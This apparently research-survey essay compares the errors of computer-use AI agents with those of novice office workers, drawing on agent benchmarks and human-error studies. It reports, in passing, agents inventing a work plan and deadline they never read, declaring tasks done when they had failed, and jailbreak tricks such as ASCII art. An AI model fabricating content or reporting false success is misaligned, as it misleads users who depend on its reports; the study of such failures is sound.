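# Whether the Errors of Computer-Use Agents Resemble Those of Novice Users

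## Computer-use agents, their mistakes and the two readings of them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. A person describes a task in ordinary language, such as finding meeting dates and emailing them to a colleague. The agent then uses the same programs, windows and menus that the person would have used. Most recent agents run on large language models that can also interpret images. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 agents from the years up to 2024 and found a shift from using a page's underlying code towards using screenshots.

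Agents use software built for people, so it is natural to compare their mistakes with people's. An agent that clicks the button next to the right one, or leaves a finished document unsaved, looks much like a novice. A novice may have little experience of computers in general, or only of the program or task at hand. An accountant who has used spreadsheets for thirty years is still a novice the first time she opens a 3D modelling program. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial matters in practice because employers and software designers have long experience of beginners and very little of agents.

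By late 2026 the best agents are ahead of people on some desktop tests and well behind them on others. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web. Three leading models exceeded the human success rate on Linux, but no model came within 25 points of the human rate on macOS or iOS. The people tested had not seen the tasks before, but they had basic software skills and so were not new to computers.

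### The loop, and where errors get in

A computer-use agent might be asked to put a total under a column of figures in a spreadsheet and save the file. It does this in a loop. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop formally for what became a widely used benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking. The agent receives an observation of the computer's state, usually a screenshot together with the instruction, and produces an action. The action changes the state, a new screenshot follows, and the cycle repeats until the agent outputs DONE or FAIL or runs out of steps. Sager and colleagues write this as *a* ~ π(· | *o*, *i*), meaning that the agent draws its action *a* from a probability distribution π, which depends on the observation *o* and the instruction *i*. The draw typically involves chance, so the same screen and instruction can lead to different clicks.

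Shen and colleagues show one step of a nearly identical task. The screenshot shows a workbook with cell A1 selected. The agent writes a short note saying that the sheet needs a SUM formula and that it should click B10 first. It then outputs a few lines of code to click a point 412 pixels across and 638 down, type =SUM(B2:B9) and press Enter. If this works, the next screenshot shows a total in B10. The agent still has to save the file, perhaps answer a dialog box about the format, and stop.

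Errors can enter at every point. A screenshot shows only part of the machine's state, and if the column continues below the edge of the window, a total of B2 to B9 leaves out rows that the agent never scrolled to. An agent can also misread what is visible. In one case from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which traces agents' errors to their later consequences, an agent misread a visible detail and then placed an order, so a small error led to a purchase that nobody could reverse.

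An agent can reason badly even when it reads the screen correctly. It might add up a column itself and type in the total as a plain number, which will be wrong as soon as anyone edits a figure above it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* describes a stranger case, in which an agent went to the email program without ever opening the relevant document. It wrote out a specific work plan, the names of collaborators and a deadline of June 26 as though it had read them.

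An agent that has written "B10" in its note must then turn that target into the correct screen coordinates for its click, a step researchers call grounding. If the click lands one row too high, the formula overwrites the last figure in the column and then refers to itself. The next screenshot will show an error message, but that helps only if the agent takes account of it in its next action. Another agent in the same collection opened the right window for writing a post but typed its draft while no text field was active. After receiving a screenshot of the result, it typed the draft again in the same way.

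The last point at which an agent can make an error is when it decides to stop. For example, it may output DONE because the total is on the screen, even though the file on the disk has not changed.

### Slips, lapses and knowledge errors

Psychologists who study human error usually first ask whether the plan or its execution was at fault. A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly, such as clicking the button next to the intended one. A lapse is a failure of memory during a task, such as forgetting a copied value. A knowledge error is a wrong plan or action that comes from not knowing how the program works. For example, someone who has never heard of formulas may add up a spreadsheet column on a calculator and type in the result.

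These terms fit agents imperfectly. A slip presupposes an intention, and the closest thing an agent has to one is the note it writes before acting. If the note names B10 and the click lands on B9, a reviewer can reasonably call that a slip. If there is no note, or the note does not reflect what produced the click, the label is a guess. People typically slip when a task is so routine that they stop paying full attention to it. Agents lack this cause, and their grounding errors come from misjudging a position in an image. A high rate of slips therefore does not identify a beginner, and field studies of office workers are needed to establish what beginners get wrong.

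The difference is starker with lapses. In the standard set-up that Shen and colleagues use, the agent receives the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots. A figure that appeared ten steps ago is no longer in the input, so unless the agent has copied it into its notes, it has to go back and look. The result resembles forgetting, but the experimenters chose the length of that history. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that sharper screenshots and a longer history could improve results, sometimes by as much as a factor of two. Some lapses therefore reflect the test at least as much as the model.

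The invented deadline fits none of the three terms well. The agent had no document to forget, it did not misclick, and ignorance of the email program does not explain the error. The closest human parallel is probably a student bluffing about a book they haven't read.

### Errors and failures

An error is a wrong step, while a failure is a wrong final state, and either can occur without the other. Someone who clicks the wrong cell, presses undo and then completes the task has made an error but has not failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which scores agents against a list of subgoals for each task, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 sometimes took over 50 steps irrelevant to any subgoal and still completed all the subgoals. An agent can also do everything right and fail, as in one OSWorld task about the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data.

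Benchmarks mostly record whether an agent failed. Each of OSWorld's 369 tasks comes with a script that inspects the machine after the agent has stopped. One script checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser, and another checks whether a generated table is accurate. The spreadsheet checks in OS-Omni open the saved workbook and compare its cells and formulas with what the task required. They do not score the clicks that led there. There is good reason to check only the result, because there are many correct ways to total a column. Xie and colleagues objected to earlier benchmarks that assumed a single solution and marked down valid alternatives.

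All-or-nothing scoring loses information. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both score zero. Shen and colleagues give the example of two models that fail the same spreadsheet task, where one may have misread the screen while the other found the right cell but never saved the edit. Partial credit recovers some of this information, and it changes the scores a great deal. OSWorld 2.0 is a harder successor to OSWorld whose tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best agent at the time completed 20.6% of those tasks outright and earned 54.8% in partial credit. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports a newer figure of 72.6%, but this is a partial-credit score on the subset of tasks that works offline, so it is at best comparable to the 54.8%.

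Some verdicts are also wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts mistaken. Either the script had rejected a valid solution, or the task was impossible, like the one about the battery. Among the 57 runs from OSWorld, the share was 17.5%. The sample contained only recorded failures, so it can't show how often benchmarks pass bad work. These errors matter more for studying the character of agents' mistakes than for ranking agents, because a capable agent's bizarre failure on an apparently trivial task may be the benchmark's error.

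To learn what went wrong in a failed attempt, a researcher needs the trace, the recorded sequence of actions and screens. Even a trace leaves room for judgement. Dong and colleagues assign each genuine failure to the earliest error that made the attempt fail, and they distinguish two kinds of repetition that can look identical on the screen. They count a planning failure if the agent kept repeating itself because it could produce no other strategy, and a checking failure if it had a workable plan but did not register that its click had no effect.

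### Beginners, or something else

On one reading, agents make beginners' mistakes and will learn to avoid them. Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents missed their targets on the screen, had limited knowledge of basic interface operations and of particular programs' features, and coped badly with unexpected windows. The same could be said of a trainee in the first week of a job. The best model at that time completed 12.24% of the OSWorld tasks. *Desktop-Delta Bench* reports that by July 2026 leading agents exceeded 85% on the benchmark's Verified version. On this reading, the remaining errors involve programs and conventions that training has not yet covered, and poor results on an iPhone are about what one would expect from somebody who learned on Linux. The improvement is real, but the scores don't show what the remaining failures look like, and those could be nothing like a beginner's.

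The other reading is that agents' errors are idiosyncratic and inconsistent, which suggests shallow competence. On this reading, agents rely on surface patterns without a usable grasp of how the software works, and fail when those patterns change. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give the best-known description of such errors. They observe that people tend to go wrong at the edges of what they know. People's mistakes cluster, so that one slip in calculus makes another likely, and vary with tiredness and distraction. People who make such mistakes also often admit that they do not know. Language models, by this account, err at seemingly random moments and across all topics. A model may be as likely to get calculus wrong as to assert that cabbages eat goats, and it will be equally confident about both. Schneier and Sanders add that this inconsistency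 makes it hard to trust a model's reasoning in problems with many steps, and most computer-use tasks have many steps.

Sager and colleagues hypothesize that one way shallow competence could arise is that an agent that reads a web page's code comes to depend on helpful labels, such as a field named "email-sender", and then fails on sites without them. The hypothesis has some support, since agents of this kind did well on an artificial test with uniform pages but scored below 10% on tasks from realistic websites. However, that evidence comes from an earlier generation of agents, and many current ones never see the code.

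Schneier and Sanders wrote about language models in general, at the start of 2025, and argued from examples rather than measurements on agents, so their claims are best treated as hypotheses to test. If errors are scattered, agents should fail on tasks that people find easy about as readily as on hard ones. If errors come without signs of ignorance, agents should output DONE after botching a task, even when they could have output FAIL. If agents are inconsistent, the same agent should pass and fail the same task on different days. The essay also lists some oddities that are rather human. Small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in people. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules are ordinary con artistry, though others, such as writing a dangerous question in ASCII art, would not work on a person.

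For Schneier and Sanders, the resemblance matters in practice because existing safeguards are designed around the kinds of mistakes people are known to make. Hospitals count surgical instruments, for example, and firms keep double-entry books. These safeguards will work on AI to the extent that it makes the same kinds of mistakes.

Each reading describes the agents' mistakes and draws an inference from them, and the description can be right even when the inference is wrong. For example, an agent that sees only its last few screens may make mistakes no person would, even if it has more than a shallow understanding of spreadsheets. Training might also remove strange errors as easily as familiar ones.

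### Four ways to compare

A user's failure profile is the whole pattern of that user's errors, and four comparisons between agents and people bring it out:

- the kinds of mistakes they make;
- the tasks they fail;
- how they do when they attempt the same task again;
- what they do after a mistake.

Groups of people, such as beginners and experts, also differ from one another on all of these, so a difference between agents and one such group is little evidence that agents fail in an alien way. A failure profile counts as alien only if it differs from the profiles of human groups by more than those profiles differ from one another.

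An agent can be human-like on one comparison and not on another because each depends on different things. The kinds of mistakes depend heavily on the interface. Anyone who has to hit small targets with a pointer will sometimes miss, so a resemblance there is unsurprising. Which tasks a user fails depends more on what that user has met before, and an agent's training is very different from a person's experience with computers. Results across repeated attempts also depend on chance and memory. The agent draws its actions from a probability distribution. A benchmark like OS-Omni also restores the machine to a clean state before each attempt and gives the agent no record of the last one, while a person would remember doing the task.

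Suppose one user completes the same half of a set of tasks every time, while another completes every task but only on every second attempt. They have the same success rate and could have the same tally of slips and lapses, but a manager could safely delegate to the first and would have to check everything from the second. Users can differ just as much in what they do after a mistake. An agent could click the wrong cell in the same crowded spreadsheets where trainees do, and then output DONE with the error message still on the screen.

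## How inexperienced people err at a computer

Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992), in *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, observed 174 clerical workers from 12 companies during their normal work. Novices made more knowledge errors than experts but no more errors of other kinds. They also spent more time handling the errors they made.

The result depends partly on who counts as a novice. Prümper and colleagues measured expertise by how long a person had worked with computers, how many programs they knew, and how much of the day they spent at the computer. The three measures gave different results, which is unsurprising, since someone can use computers for years but know only one program and use it only briefly each day. A statistical grouping of the workforce produced beginners, occasional users, frequent users and general users, and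 at least the first two could count as novices.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Health Care*, Kjeldskov, Skov and Stage (2010) follow the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen in distinguishing knowledge of the work from experience with computers. The seven nurses in their study had 2 to 31 years of nursing experience but described themselves as novices with computers. Kjeldskov and colleagues add that people rarely become expert in every part of a large program, so even a heavy user can be a beginner in a menu she opens once a year.

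Several things could explain why experience did not bring the total down. A sample of 174 may be too small to detect a slight difference. Experts may also get harder work. In the diary study *Problem solving in everyday office work*, they faced more complex problems than novices did. Experts probably also get more done in an hour, which gives them more chances to make errors.

### Wrong letters and their causes

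The effect of speed is easiest to see in typing, where everybody can do the same task and every keystroke leaves a record. In the early 1980s, Grudin's *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing* compared pupils in beginners' typing classes at a high school with six professional typists, who were told to type for speed and not to worry about errors. The pupils had an error rate of 3.2% and typed about 20 words a minute. The professionals had error rates of 0.4% to 1.9% and typed 61 to 90 words a minute. Multiplying speed by error rate shows that four of the six professionals made more errors per minute than the average pupil, and the fastest made about one and a half times as many.

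The two groups also made different kinds of error. Three quarters of the pupils' errors were substitutions of one letter for another, whereas the professionals most often typed an extra letter. Mirror-image errors, in which the typist uses the correct finger of the wrong hand and types "thind" for "think", made up 16% of the pupils' substitutions and 4% of the professionals'.

When somebody types "smsll" for "small", the little finger may have missed the A and hit the S beside it, or the typist may have used the ring finger, which normally types S. The typed text doesn't show which happened, so Grudin filmed typists' hands from above. In 42 of 44 such errors by pupils and 22 of 25 by professionals, the finger that struck the wrong key was the one that normally types it, which means the typist had selected the wrong finger. Most of the professionals' extra letters, however, were clumsy strokes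 in which one finger caught two keys.

Grudin inferred from this and the mirror-image errors that a typist specifies a hand, finger and finger position for each keystroke, and that many errors arise when one of these is wrong. The inference is persuasive, but it required film of the typists' hands. Anyone who wants to explain why a computer-use agent clicked the neighbouring button would likewise need evidence beyond the click itself.

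The professionals also varied widely. Substitutions made up 69% of one typist's errors and 4% of another's, so an average "expert pattern" describes neither typist. Any claim that an agent's errors fall outside the human range has to allow for this much variation.

### Eight classes of office error

In 1992 Zapf, Brodbeck and colleagues, from the circle of German psychologists behind the study of clerical workers, published a taxonomy of errors in office computer work, which involves much more than keystrokes. Like Grudin, they sorted errors by the process behind them. They held that a person doing a task forms a plan, keeps it in mind while carrying it out, and interprets the computer's response. Each of these steps can go wrong in conscious thought or in routine action, which gives six classes of error. Two more classes cover missing knowledge of the program and errors in hand movement.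 The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | What goes wrong | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | The user does not know a command or rule of the program | A clerk deletes a spreadsheet row to empty it, unaware that the rows below will move up |
| Thought error | The user knows the commands but plans badly | A secretary sorts a list by name before numbering the entries in order of arrival |
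| Memory error | The user forgets part of a plan under way | After a phone call, a clerk leaves the third of three reports out of a summary |
| Judgement error | The user misinterprets the computer's response | A clerk takes "read-only" to mean that the file is damaged |
| Habit error | The user performs a practised action in the wrong situation | A typist uses a shortcut from the old word processor, and the new one deletes the line |
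| Omission error | The user skips a familiar step | A manager sends the email without its attachment |
| Recognition error | The user overlooks or confuses a familiar message | A clerk dismisses a warning about unsaved changes as if it were the usual printer notice |
| Movement error | The hand misses | The mouse lands on the next item in the menu |

Habit and movement errors are slips, and memory and omission errors are lapses. Thought errors are harder to classify, because the plan is wrong even though the person knows the program well. A course on sorting would not have helped the secretary who sorted too early, because her mistake was failing to think ahead.

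The taxonomy suggests another reason why experts err as often as novices. Experience removes some errors, but it also builds habits that can cause others. A clerk who has just started with a word processor has no old shortcuts to press by accident, while a colleague who has switched programs after ten years has dozens.

Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues (1993), in *Error handling in office work with computers*, studied 198 clerical employees in Germany. They analysed 1,155 errors that two independent raters had classified the same way. The employees spent about 10% of their computer time handling errors. Some classes of error took longer to handle and led people to seek more help. More time spent on errors was also associated with more signs of emotional strain. The sample consisted of clerical employees in general, so the 10% figure is a baseline for office work, and beginners would presumably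 spend more.

### Asking for help

People turned to a colleague, an advisory service, a manual, a menu or the program's own help for more than 11% of the errors that Brodbeck and colleagues analysed. That is a high share for largely routine work, though people dealt with nearly nine errors in ten by themselves.

Recent figures on help are higher. For *Informal learning from dealing with software-related problems in the digital workplace*, Leiß and Rausch (2023) had 48 students who worked for a German software company keep a diary of their software problems for five working days. The students tried things out in 51% of the 240 problems, looked on the internet in 37% and asked another person in 34%, often combining these. They used the software's built-in help in only 7%. The comparison with the 11% is loose, because a diary of problems leaves out the typos and misplaced clicks that a trained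 observer would record. The students also weren't novices with computers, as they rated their own confidence with technology at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

In the diary study of everyday office work, people most often dealt with problems by asking others for help. Experts solved problems from their own knowledge of the field more often than novices did, but they still preferred to turn to colleagues. An expert may ask because the problem is obscure and a novice because she can't find the print button, so a record of what people asked is more useful than a count of how often they asked.

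### Learning from mistakes

As beginners improve, their errors change. Grudin looked at the pupils' typing again after a month, when they had 67% more experience. They made fewer errors overall and, like the professionals, now rarely moved a letter by more than one place. But mirror-image swaps still made up 29% of the transpositions that involved both hands, compared with 25% a month earlier and 12% for the professionals.

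How much a beginner learns from an error depends on how she responds to it. In the 1980s the psychologist Michael Frese and a colleague watched how people reacted to errors in pilot studies of software training. Some were deeply frustrated and felt trapped. They also tended not to look at the screen, so they missed what their mistake had changed. Software trainers usually tried to spare their pupils this experience by preventing errors altogether.

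*Errors in training computer skills* (1991), an experiment by Frese and others, gave 15 learners problems that were too difficult for them and gave 9 others guidance for working without errors. Some of the problems were practically impossible for a beginner, such as typing the name of the Danish coin, the øre, in the word processor WordStar. The first group later did better on tests without time pressure, but a sample of 24 people is weak evidence for a theory of training.

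*Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, by Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues, describes a later, larger experiment in which 87 students at a German university learned the spreadsheet program Excel. None had used it before, but their general computer experience varied widely, so they were not necessarily novices at computers. The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups of 29. The first group worked through the training tasks with short manuals and little else, and a poster beside the screen encouraged them with lines such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The second had the same training without the encouragement. The third followed written instructions step by step, and when someone pressed a wrong key, the experimenter corrected the mistake immediately without explaining.

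Training lasted 45 minutes. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test of near transfer, with tasks that resembled the training tasks but were more complex. A week later they took a test of far transfer, with tasks that differed more from the training, such as calculating a pay rise only for staff above a certain sales volume. They had no manual or help in either test. Raters watched the videos and counted how many small units of each task a student had completed.

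The group with the encouraging poster did best on both tests. On near-transfer tasks of medium difficulty, it completed an average of 8.7 units, compared with 6.5 for the group that had the same training without encouragement and 5.6 for the group that the experimenters had kept from making errors. On difficult far-transfer tasks, the averages were 3.5, 2.1 and 1.6. The encouraged group outperformed the error-free group by 0.63 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is large for a comparison between two kinds of training. On easy tasks, the groups did not differ.

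The students who made errors without encouragement did not do significantly better than those who made almost none. Heimbeck and colleagues think the encouragement stopped people worrying and left them free to attend to the screen, but they did not test this directly and say the reasons need further research. They also acknowledge that other researchers have had less success with error training, sometimes finding that it helped only high-ability learners.

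In Leiß and Rausch's diary study, trying things out went with less learning, and asking someone or searching the internet went with more. This does not necessarily contradict Heimbeck and colleagues, because participants rated their own learning with a single question and may have used trial and error mostly on simple problems, where there was little to learn. Heimbeck and colleagues also do not recommend blind trial and error. Their students had a short manual, a sequence of tasks and a program that responded visibly to what they did.

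### Newer software and lasting trouble

Much of the office software that clerks used in the early 1990s ran on text screens and function keys, and looked and behaved very differently from a typical desktop today. Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023) provide newer figures on lost time in *Frustration*. They asked 234 people recruited online to log every frustrating episode during one hour of ordinary computer use. On average, participants lost between 11% and 20% of the hour. The range is wide because some reported losing more than an hour, and the researchers had to interpret those entries in two ways.

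Most of the new episodes were not user errors, so this is not an update of the 10% that Brodbeck and colleagues measured. About a third of the 185 episodes involved a system that was slow, froze or crashed. Six involved accidentally choosing the wrong item, and one involved forgetting how to do something. User errors were surely more common than these counts, since people presumably do not log a wrong click that they correct in a second. The participants were also far from beginners, since 79% of them used a computer for at least six hours a day.

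Within this group, neither experience nor confidence with computers predicted how much time a person lost, as one would expect if the machine usually caused the problems. But in earlier studies that Hertzum and Hornbæk review, novices' frustrations came more often from their own errors, while those of experienced users came more often from programs that froze or crashed. Experienced users were also more often able to solve the problem, which fits the quicker error handling that Prümper and colleagues had observed.

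Some difficulties persist after long practice. Kjeldskov and colleagues tested their seven nurses on an electronic patient record when a Danish hospital was introducing it, and again after the nurses had used it for about two hours a day over 15 months. The nurses did the same seven tasks both times, and the people who analysed the videos did not know which year they were watching. Some of the difficulties had become less severe, but many remained. Hertzum and Hornbæk report that the number of problems fell only modestly and the number of critical ones did not fall. Seven nurses using one system are a small sample to generalise from. Still, a mistake that persists after long practice may come from the program's design, so its persistence is not evidence that the user is unusual.

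### The marks of a novice

A large share of knowledge errors is the clearest sign of a novice. Prümper and colleagues found that experts did better than novices only on this kind of error. A reviewer needs an agent's trace to look for the same pattern.

The evidence that novices are slow to handle errors is nearly as strong. Minutes are the natural measure for people, but for agents it is probably better to count the steps between an error and its repair, since the time per step depends heavily on the hardware.

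Seeking help is a weaker sign of inexperience because experts do it too, although a basic question is stronger evidence. Not seeking help means little if the user, like many agents in tests, has nobody to ask.

Improvement with practice is visible only over time, and it also distinguishes a beginner from a careless person who has used the program for years. The high school pupils were noticeably better typists after a month, while a professional who hits two keys with one finger may keep doing so for the rest of her career. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of practice is further training.

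A high error count does not belong on this list. Beginners often have a higher error rate when everyone does the same task, as the typists did, but the count also depends on how fast people work and how hard their tasks are. An agent that made forty errors a day, nearly all of them misplaced clicks that it corrected in the next step, would resemble an experienced clerk in a hurry more than a trainee.

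## What kinds of mistakes agents make, compared with people's

Prümper and colleagues found that knowledge errors set novices apart from experts, so these are the first thing to look for in agents' failures, but they are hard to find. Shen and colleagues inspected traces from OS-Omni and described seven types of failure, plus an eighth for faults in the benchmark. They did not compare these types with human errors. The last column of the table adds that comparison, using the classes of office error from Zapf, Brodbeck and colleagues.

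| Type of failure | What the agent does | Nearest human error |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Selects the neighbouring button or the wrong cell | Movement error (a slip) |
| Misreading | Misreads text, a label or the content of a document | Recognition or judgement error |
| Lost state | Forgets a copied value or repeats a finished part of the task | Memory error (a lapse) |
| Unsaved work | Makes the visible edit but does not save, export, send or confirm it | Omission error (a lapse) |
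| Timing and dialogs | Acts before a program has loaded, ignores a permission prompt or types into a dialog box | Recognition error |
| Wrong input | Types in the wrong field or misuses a shortcut specific to one platform | Habit error (a slip) |
| Transfer | Passes on an incomplete file or picks up the wrong one | Memory or thought error |

Shen and colleagues name grounding errors, lost state, unsaved work, and trouble with timing and platform conventions as the agents' most frequent mistakes, though they give no counts. Most office workers have probably made all of these mistakes too.

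The table has no row for knowledge errors because its types describe what a failure looks like, and a lack of knowledge can lead to any of them. In one OS-Omni task, the agent has to filter a recording of network traffic in Wireshark and save only the filtered part. The ordinary save command keeps the whole recording, so the agent has to know about a separate export command. If it used the wrong command, the failure would probably count as unsaved work, although a trainer would say that the agent did not know the program.

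### Where the resemblance breaks down

A person moving a mouse watches the pointer travel to the button, and many buttons change colour when the pointer reaches them. An agent picks a point on a screenshot and gets the next screenshot only after it has acted. In OS-Omni it may also send several commands in one step, as in the earlier spreadsheet example. If the click misses there, the formula goes into the wrong cell before the agent gets another screenshot. People also type into the wrong cell, but usually because they were looking at the keyboard.

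Working from still images also makes timing errors more likely. A person who starts typing before a window is ready notices within a second or so that no letters are appearing. An agent can't see the problem until its next screenshot, and by then it may have typed a whole paragraph into a dialog box.

Leaving work unsaved looks like the closest match between agents' mistakes and people's, since people of all levels of experience forget to save. Someone used to online documents that save automatically may not think of it. But people usually get a reminder when they close the program. Agents in OS-Omni rarely do, because its instructions for Windows, Linux and macOS forbid closing a window unless the task requires it.

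Some of the lost-state failures would be expensive outside a test. On a mock banking site, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. On a mock travel site, another made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and it missed a trip it should have booked. A person might pay twice after an interruption, or because the page didn't show that the first payment had gone through. The agents' mistakes may be partly due to the short history that OS-Omni gives them.

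Misused shortcuts, like other errors of habit, are more typical of experienced users than of beginners. An agent's nearest equivalent of a habit presumably comes from its training data. If those data contain far more Linux than macOS, the agent may press Ctrl where a Mac needs Command, as an experienced Linux user does in the first week after switching.

### Failures on tasks that people made up

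Benchmark designers choose tasks that a script can mark, which may hide some kinds of failure. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people, most of them paid crowd workers who had used chatbots before, set their own tasks instead. Two anonymous agents attempted each task side by side, and the person who set it judged which had done better. Nobody did the tasks by hand, so the study has no human errors to compare with the agents'. The 12 agents, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Operator, are also well behind those of late 2026.

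Wang and colleagues found many misplaced clicks and poor plans, which they expect training to reduce. They considered three other kinds of failure more revealing. In the first, agents lost track during long or repetitive jobs, such as converting a series of files or compiling a season's sports statistics. The agents had access to their earlier reasoning, so a short history is a less convincing explanation here than in OS-Omni.

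The second was guessing. The instructions averaged about 17 words and often left out necessary details, such as where a file was. Agents that worked only through the screen typically made an assumption and carried on, and the errors compounded. New employees who are afraid of looking foolish do the same. The agents had a command for asking the user, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator used it well, so only some agents had this problem.

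The third was poor control of small actions. Agents scrolled badly, clicked on things that were not buttons, and added to the old text in a field when they should have replaced it. These look more like a beginner's errors than any in OS-Omni's table. A beginner may well not know that clicking in a filled-in field leaves the old text there. But an experienced person can make the same mistake out of habit, because clicking in a browser's address bar usually selects the whole address, so typing replaces it.

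One agent, CoAct-1, made errors that a beginner could not make. Besides clicking, it can write code and call other software, and it often did so for ordinary tasks that were easier to do by hand. The resulting errors did not appear on the screen, so people watching could not see what had gone wrong. The closest human equivalent is a programmer who spends longer writing a script than the task would take by hand.

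Users do describe agent errors caused by a lack of knowledge. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses 221 Reddit posts and 14 interviews about agents that browse the web. It lists gaps in knowledge among the causes of bad planning, along with misunderstood instructions and failure to break a task into steps. People post about failures that annoyed them, so these accounts don't show how common such gaps are.

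### One click on a slide number

For *CUADebug* (2026), human experts reviewed the traces of failed OSWorld runs to find the earliest step that introduced the fatal mistake. In one run, the agent had to turn a presentation's barely visible slide numbers red in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint.

The agent first opened the master view, which controls what appears on every slide. The slide number there is a tiny piece of text inside a larger frame. The agent clicked the text once to select it, but a single click selected the frame. It then went through several formatting steps and reported success, though the number was still faint grey. The bad click came many steps before the end of the run, and the final screen didn't show which action had caused the failure.

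The experts labelled this a grounding error, meaning the agent aimed at the wrong element. Their scheme also has a label for using the wrong kind of click, which seems to fit at least as well. The choice of label matters for a comparison with novices because aiming at the wrong element is a slip, while using a single click where the program needs a double click is a slip only if the agent can tell the two apart, and otherwise a knowledge error.

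A beginner could make the same click because they don't know that the frame and the text inside it are separate. A regular PowerPoint user could make it as a habit error, because selecting a frame in PowerPoint and choosing a colour recolours all the text in it. Someone with stiff fingers might double-click so slowly that the program registers two single clicks. All three would leave much the same trace as the agent, just as Grudin could not tell from the typed page which finger had hit the wrong key.

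A second text box would help show whether a person didn't know the rule or just slipped. Someone who doesn't know the rule will again click only once, while someone who slipped will probably get it right. The same test would work on an agent. If it edited other text boxes correctly and failed only on this tiny one, it probably misread the image. If it clicked only once on every text box, it would look much more like a beginner.

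### What the labels can and cannot show

An early draft of *CUADebug* counts 184 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5. Experts attributed 110 of them to reasoning and control, which covers ignoring a stated requirement, stopping too early and misremembering an earlier result. They attributed 36 to perception and 13 to the computer environment or the benchmark. The other 25, only about one in seven, were grounding and interaction failures, in which the agent chose the right operation but carried it out badly.

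The count includes only failed runs, and only the one error that caused each failure, so it leaves out any misclick that the agent later corrected. The psychologists who watched office workers did record corrected errors. The two sets of proportions are therefore not comparable, and they don't show that agents misclick less than people do.

A person in a hurry could easily make some of the agents' perception errors. In one run, an agent had to compute monthly sales totals and plot them as a line chart. At step 21, it reasoned as if "Points and Lines" were already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. The finished chart had points and no lines. Two experts identified the same step as the error and gave it the same label. Zapf, Brodbeck and colleagues would call this mistake a recognition error.

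The draft's scheme has 29 subtypes but, like OS-Omni's table, no label for not knowing how a program works. Errors caused by this lack of knowledge might be labeled "impossible plan" or wrong subgoals instead. A low count of knowledge errors in such data would therefore be weak evidence that agents rarely make them.

The categories also depend on who draws them up. The August 2026 version of *CUADebug* covers 204 failures and has five main categories, one more than the draft. In an experiment described in the draft, Gemini 2.5 Pro built its own scheme from scratch as it read the failures from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In four attempts, with the cases in a different random order each time, it never produced the same subtype name twice. The only attempt that got through all 144 cases ended with 40 subtypes and was still adding more. The schemes were more similar in substance than in name, but each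 included only 15% to 28% of the human subtypes.

Automated diagnosis is unreliable even with the human scheme. The best system chose the same broad category as the experts in 61% of Claude's failures. This is a reason to be cautious about any large count of agent errors labelled by a language model.

### Comparing everything that users do

Another approach avoids diagnosing errors and compares all the actions of people and agents on the same tasks. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, built a system called MAP for this purpose. It labels a trace at four levels:

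- **operations**, the raw inputs, such as a click, a keypress or a scroll;
- **functions and consequences**, what an input did in the program, such as selecting a button and so closing a dialog box;
- **methods**, the procedure that a run of actions carries out, such as adding page numbers to a text document;
- **goals**, the outcome the user was working towards, such as exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF.

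Fixed rules assign the operation and function labels, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, assigns most of the other labels. Its method labels matched human annotators' labels for about 80% of actions. Most of the errors the researchers checked were about where one method ended and the next began.

The traces come from an earlier dataset by the same group, which *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) describes. Eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each did 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as making a bar chart of books read or putting a ten-inch frying pan in an online shopping cart. They could look up instructions on the web and had about eight minutes per task. The sighted group had used computers for 20 years on average, and the blind or low-vision group for nearly 19. MAP uses 30 of the tasks.

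The MAP paper also uses two agents. One had a mouse and keyboard, and the other had only a keyboard, to imitate a person using a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. The paper does not name the model behind them. The dataset contains runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B. Qwen finished none of the tasks by keyboard alone, whereas 77% of the keyboard agent's traces in MAP end in the goal that people most often reached. The agents were therefore almost certainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and the results may not hold for its successors.

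### How MAP measures similarity

MAP scores any two traces in three ways. One is sequence similarity, which measures whether the same things happen in the same order. A program lines up the two traces, adding a point for each matching label and subtracting one for each mismatch or gap. The similarity score is the share of positions that match.

To measure pattern similarity, MAP counts recurring runs of one, two or three actions in each trace, ignoring the overall order. It then compares the two lists of counts, *u* and *v*, by their cosine, *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|). Suppose a person's trace contains the run "move pointer, click" three times and "click, type" once, while an agent's contains the first run once and the second three times. The cosine is (3×1 + 1×3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6, or 60 on MAP's scale. Two traces with the same proportions would score 100. The final score gives longer runs more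 weight.

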